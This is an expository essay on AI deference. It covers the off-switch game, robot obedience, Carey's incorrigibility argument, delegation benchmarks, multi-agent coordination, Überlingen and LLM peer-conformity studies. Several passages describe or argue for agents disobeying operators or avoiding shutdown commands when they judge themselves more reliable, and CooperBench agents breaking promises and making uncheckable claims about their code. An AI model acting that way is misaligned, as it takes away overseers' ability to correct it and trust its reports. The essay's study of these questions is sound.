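An operator can hand decisions to its agent and take them back. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game to examine whether the agent has a reason to let it do so. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human, who either permits the plan or switches the robot off. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. Being off has a value of 0.

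Suppose A thinks a flight has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its operator and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Launching at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If A waits and the operator always recognises a bad flight, only the good flights go ahead, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Letting the operator decide therefore adds 6 to the expected value.

A defers because a stop order is evidence that the flight was a bad idea. If the switch worked at random, waiting could never be better than A's best alternative. A also gains nothing by waiting if it is certain about the flight's value.

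Real operators make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and permits a plan with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−value/β))

where β measures how noisy the human's choices are. The table shows the expected value of waiting for the agent above and for a more confident one that gives the bad outcome only a 5% chance:

| Noise β | Operator permits a good flight | Operator permits a bad flight | Waiting, unsure agent | Waiting, confident agent |
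|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 7.00 | 9.50 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 6.06 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 2.74 | 5.64 |
| 100 | 52% | 45% | 0.97 | 4.54 |
| Launching at once | – | – | 1.00 | 8.50 |

The unsure agent should wait unless the operator is practically guessing. The confident agent should bypass even an operator with a noise of 5, who stops 98% of bad flights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

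If the agent's beliefs about the value follow a bell curve, they show that the benefit of waiting over the best alternative is

variance × responsiveness − |average value| × probability that the human overrules the agent

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with the plan's value. The first term is the benefit of the human's information, and the second is what the agent would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any kind of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

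A designer could make an agent more willing to wait by making it less certain, but an agent that is too uncertain can't tell which plans are worth proposing. An agent also has less reason to wait when it can learn in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disable its off switch, find out elsewhere whether the plan is good, and then decide for itself.

### Should robots be obedient?

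In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a human wants from the human's orders. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. The human knows how much each feature of an action, such as its speed or noise, matters, but sometimes gives the wrong order.

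Suppose A's operator has always avoided noise near hospitals and now orders a flight over one to save a few seconds. A may conclude that the order is a mistake. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and chooses the best action given all the orders so far does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better if the human ever gives a wrong order. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the mistakes also slow its learning.

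The result can reverse when the robot's model is wrong. If A's model includes flight time and battery use but not noise, every order to fly around the hospital looks like a mistake to A. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient, but they still did better than one that always obeyed.

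How a robot learned the human's preferences also mattered. One robot used no prior and picked the preferences that made the human's orders most probable. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it followed the first order it received as long as some preferences could justify that order, and it acted the same even if it assumed the wrong error rate for the human.

Milli and colleagues used the first property to build a test. The robot obeys ten orders and checks, for each one, whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had come first. If it would have refused more than a few, its model probably lacks a feature, and the robot obeys from then on. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the results of the others. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of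 obedience for now.

### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a shutdown command is most necessary when the system has a fault, and that this is when the incentive to obey can disappear. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the system considers both equally likely. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead and values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both better than 1. The system learns θ from the human's order, but it takes the risky action whichever value θ has. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1 and the formula is wrong, the human loses 50, and the gains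 in the other cases are too small to make up for this. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the system treats it as more evidence about θ.

If the programmers instead force the system to shut down on command, the human can stop every faulty system and gain 1 from every working one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty system may avoid situations in which the command would reach it. Carey considers rewarding the system for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a working system shut down. A reward equal to what the system gives up by shutting down makes it indifferent, so it will avoid the command for even the slightest benefit.

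One reply is that a system can detect its own faults, as in the ten-order test, but Carey argues that the test relies on other parts of the model that may also be wrong. A system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and records both as the same action, will seem to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then choose the bad action indefinitely.

Another reply is to give the system a model broad enough to include the truth, which fits Milli and colleagues' finding that extra features do little harm. Carey accepts that the original theorems hold if the model has no errors, but considers it intractable to reason about every possible world and set of values. Later work supports this doubt. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that inferring preferences from behaviour is highly sensitive to many plausible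 modelling errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that none of the three main models of human behaviour is robust to small perturbations.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one. The mathematics of the off-switch result still holds despite the objection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It accepts the off-switch result as an exception to this thesis, but cites Carey on how fragile the result is.

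### Reliability and authority

Suppose A's operator has stopped 20 flights and was right 14 times. With a flat prior, the operator's estimated reliability is 15/22, or 68%, which is lower than A's 75%. If the operator were a peer, A would follow its own analysis whenever the two disagreed, and if their errors were independent, A would be right in 58% of those disagreements.

One could argue that A should treat its operator the same way. A works for the operator's benefit, so each mistaken order it follows harms the operator. Milli and colleagues' theorem shows how much harm a capable agent could prevent by refusing such orders, and the toddler example shows that some people should not have control. On this view, A should defer to the operator as much as the operator's record supports, and defer more if that record improves.

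The first objection is that an order, unlike a report, can be right for reasons unrelated to whether the corridor is clear. The operator may have stopped a flight because the customer cancelled or a neighbour complained about the noise. A later finding that the corridor was clear would not show that such an order was wrong, so 14 out of 20 may be too low. The operator also owns the drones and has to answer for any damage, which gives it a claim to decide what risks to take even when A could predict the outcome better. People accept this at work, where an employee can follow a manager's decision without believing it is the best one.

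The second objection is that A's estimates may be faulty. Suppose A is 90% sure that a stop order is mistaken. Ignoring the order would gain 10 if A is right and lose 50 if A is wrong, so A expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that A has a hidden fault, and that the order is justified whenever A has one. The expected result of ignoring the order is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 50 = −1.4. A should obey if the chance of a fault is above about 7%.

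A could include this chance in its own calculation, but the same fault may affect that estimate too. A also can't count on its confidence dropping when something has gone wrong. In Lin and colleagues' tests, language-model agents on long tasks became overconfident only in the later stages, and averages over whole runs hid this. A system with Carey's sign error would also remain fully confident.

This is a strong reason to keep the operator's right to stop A outside A's calculation. Relatedly, *Human Control* (2023) proves that a policy that might disobey a shutdown request can't guarantee a better outcome than shutting down. A will sometimes obey a mistaken stop, but a delayed parcel is usually easier to put right than a crash. Stopping must also be safe, so a drone in the air should land rather than cut its power.

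The argument for always accepting an order to stop is weaker for other instructions, and doesn't justify obeying all of them. Obeying an order to fly a drone into a crowd, for example, could do far more harm than refusing it. Obedience also doesn't resolve the conflict when two companies' operators send their drones to the same place.

The operator's authority determines what A does, but A can still disagree. A can stop the flight while still thinking that the corridor is probably clear, and it should tell the operator why it thinks so. The operator's record helps A judge when to object or ask for confirmation, and A's own record helps the operator decide which choices to leave to A.

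### Asking first

Waiting for the human in the off-switch game is effectively asking for permission. When the operator may know something A doesn't, asking is like any other check, and A should do it if the answer is likely to help more than the interruption hurts. A may also need to ask when it knows all the facts, if it lacks permission to act on them.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether language models recognise the difference. Its 156 short scenarios cover files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. For example, if a user asks the model to clean up generated files, moving one to a recoverable trash folder is different from deleting it permanently.

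Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios independently. At least two chose the same label for 149 of them, which was acting for 69, asking permission for 71, requesting a fact for eight and refusing for one. Their agreement was only moderate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. Pochampally therefore treats the labels as a reference point rather than as the truth.

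Ten models judged each scenario five times and matched the majority label in 51% to 73% of cases. A simple keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, matched it in 69% and beat eight of the models. But the benchmark also has 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. The keyword rule changed its answer in only nine pairs, while the models' rate of acting moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them. High agreement with the labels can therefore come from a rule that ignores most of what matters. These are the changes in how often the models chose to act:

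| Change within the pair | Effect on choosing to act |
|---|---|
| The user did not request the action | 78 to 100 points lower |
| The action can't be undone | 17 to 63 points lower |
| A mistake would be more costly | 0 to 65 points lower |
| Other people will see the result | From 17 points lower to 2 points higher |

The models treated the user's request as a much stricter limit than the students did. The share of students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53% when there was no request. The effects of stakes and reversibility are less certain, because 13 of the 24 pairs that tested them also changed something else.

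Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and the option of asking the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but 4.2% of its tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40% to 6.7%. The tasks also didn't mention permission, and the models had to construct the action themselves instead of being shown one. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the drop, but an operator should not assume that a model will ask as often when it carries out a plan as when it judges one.

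When a model asked a simple permission question and got a fixed reply of "yes", it proceeded in 117 of 120 cases. It often didn't proceed when the question also offered alternatives or asked about timing. After timing questions, only a third of attempts went ahead. An agent that needs both a fact and permission should therefore ask for each explicitly.

The models did far better when a written policy determined the right choice. Three of them scored between 97% and 100% on deciding whether to act or ask, although most of these cases were synthetic. An operator can therefore avoid much of the ambiguity by listing the actions that always need permission, such as permanent deletions or flights over a hospital. A then doesn't have to infer the limits of its authority from how often the operator has been right.

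## When should an agent change its own plan to avoid a conflict?

A and B can both be right that a corridor is clear and still collide in it. Suppose one drone from each company approaches a corridor that has room for only one of them. Each can hold its course or give way, and A's loss depends on what both do:

| | B gives way | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| A holds course | 0 | 100 |
| A gives way | 5 | 2 |

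If both agents give way, they lose time and still have to settle who goes first, so A loses more than if it gives way alone.

B's record of corridor reports doesn't help A here, because what matters is B's predictability. If B gives way with probability q, A's expected losses are:

- holding course: 100 × (1 − q)
- giving way: 5 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 3q

Holding course is better only if q is above 98/103, or about 0.95.

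Suppose A has kept a separate record of such encounters, and B gave way in 18 of 20. With a flat prior, the estimate is 0.86, the same as for B's reports, but here that is too low to justify holding course. Holding course would have an expected loss of 13.6, compared with 4.6 for giving way. Starting from a flat prior, A would need to see B give way in 19 straight encounters before holding course. With two failures already on B's record, A would need to see B give way in another 40 straight encounters.

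A's expected loss is lower when its peer, B, never gives way than when B usually does. If B always holds its course, A gives way every time and loses 2. If B gives way 95% of the time, A's best choice has an expected loss of about 4.85.

### When both agents reason alike

B faces the same losses and can do the same calculation. If neither has a record of the other, each starts at 0.5 and gives way, so each loses 5. If only one had given way, they would have lost a total of 2.

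Keeping records can make this worse. Each agent sees the other give way and counts it as a success. After 19 encounters, both estimates pass 0.95, and in the twentieth both drones hold their course and collide. Both records are accurate, but each agent treats the other's behaviour as a fixed habit, when it is a response to the same uncertainty and will change at the same time as its own.

The agents could choose at random instead. If each gives way with probability 98/103, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. But they still lose an average of 4.85 each, only slightly less than if both always gave way, and they collide about once in 424 encounters.

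### Rules, safe plans and waiting

A right-of-way rule solves the problem by treating the two drones differently. If the drone on the right always goes first, one passes and the other loses 2. A rule that favoured the drone on the left would work just as well if both agents used it.

The threshold of 0.95 still applies when A has the right of way, but A should now count only the encounters in which the rule required B to give way. Suppose there were 12 of these among the 20, and B gave way in all of them. B had the right of way both times it held its course. A's estimate then rises from 0.86 to 13/14, or 0.93. This is still slightly below the threshold, but A may also know that nearly all licensed drones obey the rule, which would justify a higher prior.

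A can also look for a plan that is safe whatever B does. For example, A's drone might climb to a height reserved for A's company, at a loss of 3. Climbing is better than giving way if q is above one third, and better than holding course if q is below 0.97. For most peers that A doesn't know well, q will fall between these limits, so A often doesn't need to predict them precisely.

Waiting may be better still. Suppose A can slow down at a loss of 1, see what B does, and then pass or give way. With q at 0.86, the expected loss is about 1.3. This works only if B moves first. If B also slows down to watch A, neither learns anything. They could each wait a random whole number of seconds from one to ten, which leaves a one in ten chance of another tie.

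Delay itself can also be harmful. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, imagine a bullied teenager who goes on struggling while household and school devices disagree about whether he needs help.

### Promises and rules for breaking them

A could also try to work out B's plan from B's movements, but these can mislead. Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, describes a robot that sees another heading for exit 2 and therefore chooses exit 1. The second robot is only going to exit 2 to pick something up and also intends to leave by exit 1, so the first robot's attempt to coordinate causes a clash.

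Jennings argues that all coordination can be reduced to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something, which lets others plan around it. A convention is a policy for when to reconsider a commitment and what to do then. (The word is broader in everyday use, where a right-of-way rule is also a convention.) Commitments should be fairly stable, since otherwise there is little point in making them, but an agent should be able to drop them when circumstances change.

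One of Jennings's sample conventions is for agents that can't send many messages:

1. Reconsider a commitment if its goal has been reached, has become impossible, or no longer serves its purpose. In any of these cases, drop it.
2. If the goal has been reached, tell every agent with a related commitment.
3. If the commitment was dropped for another reason, tell every agent whose own goal can't succeed without it.
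4. Tell agents for which it was merely useful only if there is room for more messages.

Suppose B has promised to wait outside the corridor, but its battery runs low and it has to fly through at once. A's safe passage depends on that promise, so B must warn A immediately. B doesn't need to warn a third company that only hoped to save a minute by following it.

These warnings can matter more to A than how often B keeps its promises. Suppose B keeps 90% of its promises to give way. If it breaks the rest without warning, A's expected loss is 10 from holding course and 4.7 from giving way. Now suppose B warns A in time in four out of five cases in which it breaks a promise, and A then loses 3 by changing course late. A's expected loss from holding course drops to 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 100, or about 2.2, so A should rely on the promise. A should therefore record promises broken with a warning separately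 from those broken without one.

An agent also has to decide how often to reconsider its plans. Jennings reports experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, did better than agents that sometimes reconsidered, and "cautious" agents did worst. More sophisticated conventions for reconsidering became much more useful when the environment changed quickly. Bold agents also have the advantage of being easier for their peers to predict, because they keep to their plans.

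Messages can't remove all uncertainty, though. If B promises to give way and A confirms, A can't be sure that B received the confirmation. Jennings cites a proof that when messages may get lost, agents can't reach complete mutual belief, in which each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The agents therefore need a default for when communication fails, such as a right-of-way rule.

### Broken promises between coding agents

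Language-model agents that write software face a similar problem when two of them change the same program. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program without seeing the other's instructions. The researchers had confirmed that the features were compatible by writing a joint solution for each set. But in 77% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflicted unless someone adapted them.

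The agents worked at the same time on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. Each could take up to 100 actions. An automated process then merged their changes, and a small model settled trivial differences such as formatting. The pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, around 50% below the rate for one agent that added both features. All five models did worse in pairs, although one also did badly alone. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. The single agent knew both sets of instructions, so part of the gap reflects the difficulty of sharing that knowledge. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

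Messages substantially reduced the number of conflicts when the program merged the changes, but they didn't raise the success rate. Two agents can avoid editing the same lines and still write code that doesn't work together. Khatua and colleagues found three main problems:

- Messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents sometimes left direct questions unanswered.
- Agents broke explicit promises or made claims about their code that the other couldn't check.
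- Agents misjudged what their partner was planning or could see, and overwrote changes they expected to merge cleanly.

Some pairs divided up the roles or the parts of the program, or negotiated a solution. This was rare but often led to success.

*AECP* (2026), a proposed protocol for coding agents, treats broken promises and ignored plans as two forms of one problem, which is that agents communicate but then don't do what they said. It therefore records each agent's commitments and checks the finished code against them. In the drone example, A would compare B's flights with the routes B announced. This could also show when A was at fault for ignoring a route that B had announced correctly.

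Better messages are only one possible remedy. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies pairs of agents that may not know about each other, and identifies four design choices: when each agent acts, what it can see of the other's work, whether the two can communicate, and how their changes become one program. If the agents took turns, for example, the second could see the first one's finished code, but the work would take longer.

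### Sharing the correction

Two drones can sometimes avoid a collision without choosing which one gives way. In reciprocal collision avoidance, a method from robotics, each robot makes half of the necessary change of course and assumes the other will make the rest. If each made the whole change, both would turn further than necessary.

Suppose A's and B's drones are about to pass 10 metres apart but need a gap of 30. They are 20 metres short, so each should move 10 metres away from the other. The result depends on whether B does its part:

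| What B does | Gap if A moves 10 metres | Gap if A moves 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 10 metres away | 30 | 40 |
| Keeps its course | 20 | 30 |
| Moves 10 metres towards A | 10 | 20 |

If B keeps its course, A can recalculate and correct again. But if A makes only half of the remaining correction each time, it will still be 5 metres short after the second round and 2.5 after the third. A would be safer if it noticed after the first round that B isn't cooperating and made the rest of the correction itself, if there is time.

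A full correction protects A if B does nothing, but not if B moves the wrong way. The drones must therefore agree on which way each will move as well as how far. If they approach head-on, they move apart when each turns to its own right, but may still collide when one turns to its right and the other to its left, because both then move to the same side.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both crews had tried to avoid the collision by descending. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

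Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby traffic and then, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate their first instructions so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The aircraft were at the same flight level, about 36,000 feet, under the control of a single controller in Zurich:

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
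| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller orders a quick descent |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew complies | The crew starts to descend; TCAS: "climb" |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent"; the crew complies | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports its TCAS descent by radio | |
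| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew continues to descend |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned the descent again, but the crew kept descending.

The controller gave his order too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. Even so, the BFU concluded that the order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Either plan could have prevented the collision, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

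The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's instructions, and when they descended faster, the height difference between the aircraft shrank. TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite, but only under certain conditions. One is that the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The BFU found that the conditions had not been met.

The two crews had also learned different rules. The Tupolev's operating manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's operator based its training on American guidance that the BFU considered clear. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules didn't settle the matter, because they described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their own judgement. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory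 rules among the causes of the accident.

The controller didn't know about the conflicting instructions. He was working at two stations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and a visual warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone. He missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending because other radio calls partly drowned it out. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend and, believing the danger was over, had turned to a third aircraft. Jennings had warned that in any system with a central controller, the controller needs information from everyone, and the others may be unable to work if it fails.

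In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do something else, unless this would be too dangerous. In 2004 it called for uniform rules forbidding pilots from manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. It also wanted aircraft to send these instructions to controllers automatically, so that controllers would no longer depend on a radio call to learn of them.

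The BFU's argument for giving TCAS priority applies even when TCAS does not have the better plan, because TCAS works only if each crew can count on the other to comply. If a pilot overrides it, even for what seems a good reason, the other crew's response becomes dangerous. For the same reason, A's operator should agree in advance not to override an emergency manoeuvre that another drone is relying on, even though it otherwise has the authority to do so.

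### When one agent's mistake is enough

So far, a conflict has required two incompatible actions. Sometimes a single agent can impose a result on everyone else. Suppose five companies' agents share a corridor that is closed after a storm, and any one of them can reopen it for all. They all want to reopen it only if it is safe. If it is unsafe, each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one reopens it is

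1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. In the paper's model, each agent's estimate of an act's value has a random error and is as likely to be too high as too low. Even if the group's average estimate is accurate, the most optimistic member decides whether the act happens, so the problem can arise when no one is selfish or biased towards acting. If the act's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

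One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done. Austin thought the rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an act. If all five agents must agree to reopen a safe corridor, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it unsafe, there is a 41% chance that it stays closed. The table shows how often different rules lead to each mistake:

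| Who must judge the corridor safe | Unsafe corridor reopened | Safe corridor kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 41% | 0.001% |
| One agent chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| At least four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote is a good choice if both mistakes are equally harmful. But suppose reopening an unsafe corridor causes a loss of 1,000, keeping a safe one closed causes a loss of 10, and safe and unsafe corridors are equally common. The expected loss is then 4.3 with a majority vote, 2.1 if all five must agree to reopen the corridor, and 0.6 if at least four must agree.

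These figures assume that the agents make errors independently. If all five agents use the same faulty map and always make the same mistake, the chance of reopening an unsafe corridor is 10% under every rule, so the curse disappears and voting no longer helps.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone or to block an action alone, enough that such decisions are no longer expected to happen too often. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

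The first option is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and the agents may not know who else is able to act. If the question is whether to publish dangerous information, sharing can itself be the harmful act.

Second, each agent can correct its own judgement. A's decision to reopen the corridor makes a difference only if the other four have decided against it. Suppose safe and unsafe corridors are equally common and each agent is right 90% of the time. If A judges the corridor safe and the other four judge it unsafe, the probability that it is safe is only about 0.14%. A can calculate this without hearing from the others.

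But if all five reasoned this way, none would reopen the corridor even when all of them judged it safe, much like two drones that both give way. Bostrom and colleagues avoid this by having each agent raise its threshold for acting only as far as is best for the group. In their example, the values of possible acts and the errors in the agents' estimates each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent should then act if its estimate is above 0 when it is alone, above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

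Under the third way, agents keep their own opinions but do not act on them unilaterally, following the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They might let the tallest person decide, which removes the excess of action but doesn't protect them if that person has poor judgement. They could also follow existing laws or customs, or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, each agent can ask itself whether a majority would approve, though it may overestimate how many others share its view.

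The main objection is that many people who acted alone were right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether following their principle throughout history would have made things better.

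An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession against Bostrom and colleagues. But even if we don't know whether conformity would have helped, it doesn't follow that acting alone did. People may also remember successful rebels better than failed ones. Bostrom and colleagues add that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly, in which case the curse would have helped to correct this. An agent in such a society would have a reason not to become more cautious. The principle is more convincing where nothing else discourages agents from acting alone.

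The choice of voters matters too. If Ellsberg had considered the views of the wider public as well as those of people with access to the documents, the vote might have gone the other way. Counting only those who are able to act can favour action, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the means to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that voters may also have reason to exclude an agent that intends to act whatever the result, since it would influence their decisions without accepting any limit on its own.

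## Do language-model agents follow their peers for the right reasons?

If five agents report that a corridor is closed, a sixth may adopt their answer because they have usually been right, or because there are five of them. When the five are right, both reasons lead to the same result. To tell which reason the agent is following, researchers construct cases in which the peers' track record supports a different answer from the one they now give, and check what the agent would have answered alone.

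Earlier work mostly looked for conformity. BenchForm, a 2025 benchmark by Weng, Chen and Wang, tests whether language models go along with other agents. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that BenchForm revealed that working together can lead models into groupthink and make them less accurate. This result shows that models follow peers who are wrong, but it doesn't show whether the models had good reason to trust those peers.

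### Majorities without a record

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a question along with five peers' answers and reasons. They secretly told some number of the peers, from none to all five, to argue for a wrong answer. The agent had no history with any of the peers. The six main models date from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemma 3 12B.

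Most models resisted one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Gemma's fell below 10% with five. In a separate test, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, showed a similar weakness.

An agent that gave every answer equal weight would start to switch at about three misleading peers, so the collapse at that point doesn't by itself show surrender to the majority. Suppose all six agents are equally reliable, the honest ones are right, and the misleading ones agree on the same wrong answer. Counting the agent's own answer, the right answer leads four to two with two misleading peers, ties with three, and loses with four. The agent had no way of knowing that some peers had been instructed to mislead it. However, all six agents in this part of the study were copies of the same model, so agreement among the peers deserved less weight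 than agreement among five independent sources.

Some of the agents' other behaviour is harder to justify. Ko and colleagues varied the length of a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, and longer arguments lowered the agent's accuracy more. A language model can generate extra paragraphs with very little computation, so length is poor evidence that it has checked anything. More capable models were also better at misleading the agent. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 sometimes misled agents based on Qwen2.5 more than GPT-4o did, and the researchers suspect that a familiar style makes an argument more persuasive. If so, the agent puts the most trust in the peers most likely to share its mistakes.

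### Agreement in place of reliability

KAIROS, a benchmark from Song, Pala and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, adds a shared history. It simulates a quiz, and an earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), describes how the researchers construct each round:

1. The model answers the question alone. The researchers also estimate how confident it is, which in the final version they do by sampling several answers.
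2. They write a history of earlier rounds, in which a peer agreed with the model in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases.
3. They randomly give each peer a role for the current question.
4. The model sees the history and the peers' answers, and answers again.

The peers' answers depend on whether the model was right alone:

| Role | If the model was right | If the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Same right answer | Same wrong answer |
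| Oppose, hard | Most plausible wrong answer | Another plausible wrong answer |
| Oppose, easy | Least plausible wrong answer | Right answer |

Two measures describe how peers affect a model's answers. Resistance is the share of its originally right answers that stay right, and utility is the share of its originally wrong answers that become right. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right alone. With peers, it still gets 60 of those right and corrects six of the other 30. Its resistance is 86%, its utility is 20%, and its accuracy drops from 70% to 66%, a relative loss of 5.7%. A model that ignored its peers would have a resistance of 100% and a utility of zero.

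The history shows how often a peer agreed with the model, but not which answers were true. It also doesn't help predict who is right on the current question, because the researchers assign roles without regard to the history, and one role in three gives the right answer in either column of the table. A peer is therefore right a third of the time whether it has always agreed with the model or never has.

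Following a familiar peer in this quiz is a mistake, which Song and colleagues call rapport bias, but the same habit can be sensible elsewhere. If agent A is usually right and its errors are independent of agent B's, frequent agreement between them is some evidence that B is reliable too. KAIROS removes this connection between agreement and reliability without telling the model, so it is a better measure of how strongly familiarity affects an answer than of whether a model can learn from a real track record.

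In the final results, models lost more right answers than they gained, with a relative loss of 5.65% for models with up to 32 billion parameters and 3.64% for larger ones. A prompt that encouraged confidence and independent judgement turned the larger models' loss into a gain of 0.12%, but increased the smaller models' loss to 11.25%. Telling a small model to trust itself more does not make its own answer more accurate. Asking models to reflect on and revise their answers also made the smaller ones worse.

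For smaller models, Song and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers during training. The best compromise used training examples with peers present and rewarded only the final answer. It averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers. They conclude that carefully designed training improves both accuracy and robustness. Training did make the models more accurate, but they remained sensitive to peers, whose presence still lowered accuracy by 7.5% in relative terms.

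### Swapping the reliable peer

Zhou and colleagues test more directly whether a model uses a track record. In their first experiments, a model has two peers and sees five earlier rounds. One peer is right in all five and in the current round, while the other is wrong in all six. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, in this setting, then changed the current round in one of two ways. In the swap test, the reliable peer is wrong and the unreliable one is right. In the all-wrong test, both are wrong.

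Different ways of using peers produce different patterns of results. The first three rows below are calculated for a model that is right 65% of the time alone, which was Qwen's accuracy on mathematics after separate training without peers. The last two rows are Qwen's actual results with peers:

| What the model does | Normal | Swapped | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the better record | 100% | 0% | 0% |
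| Ignores both peers | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Solves the problem, then picks one of the peers' answers | 82% | 82% | 0% |
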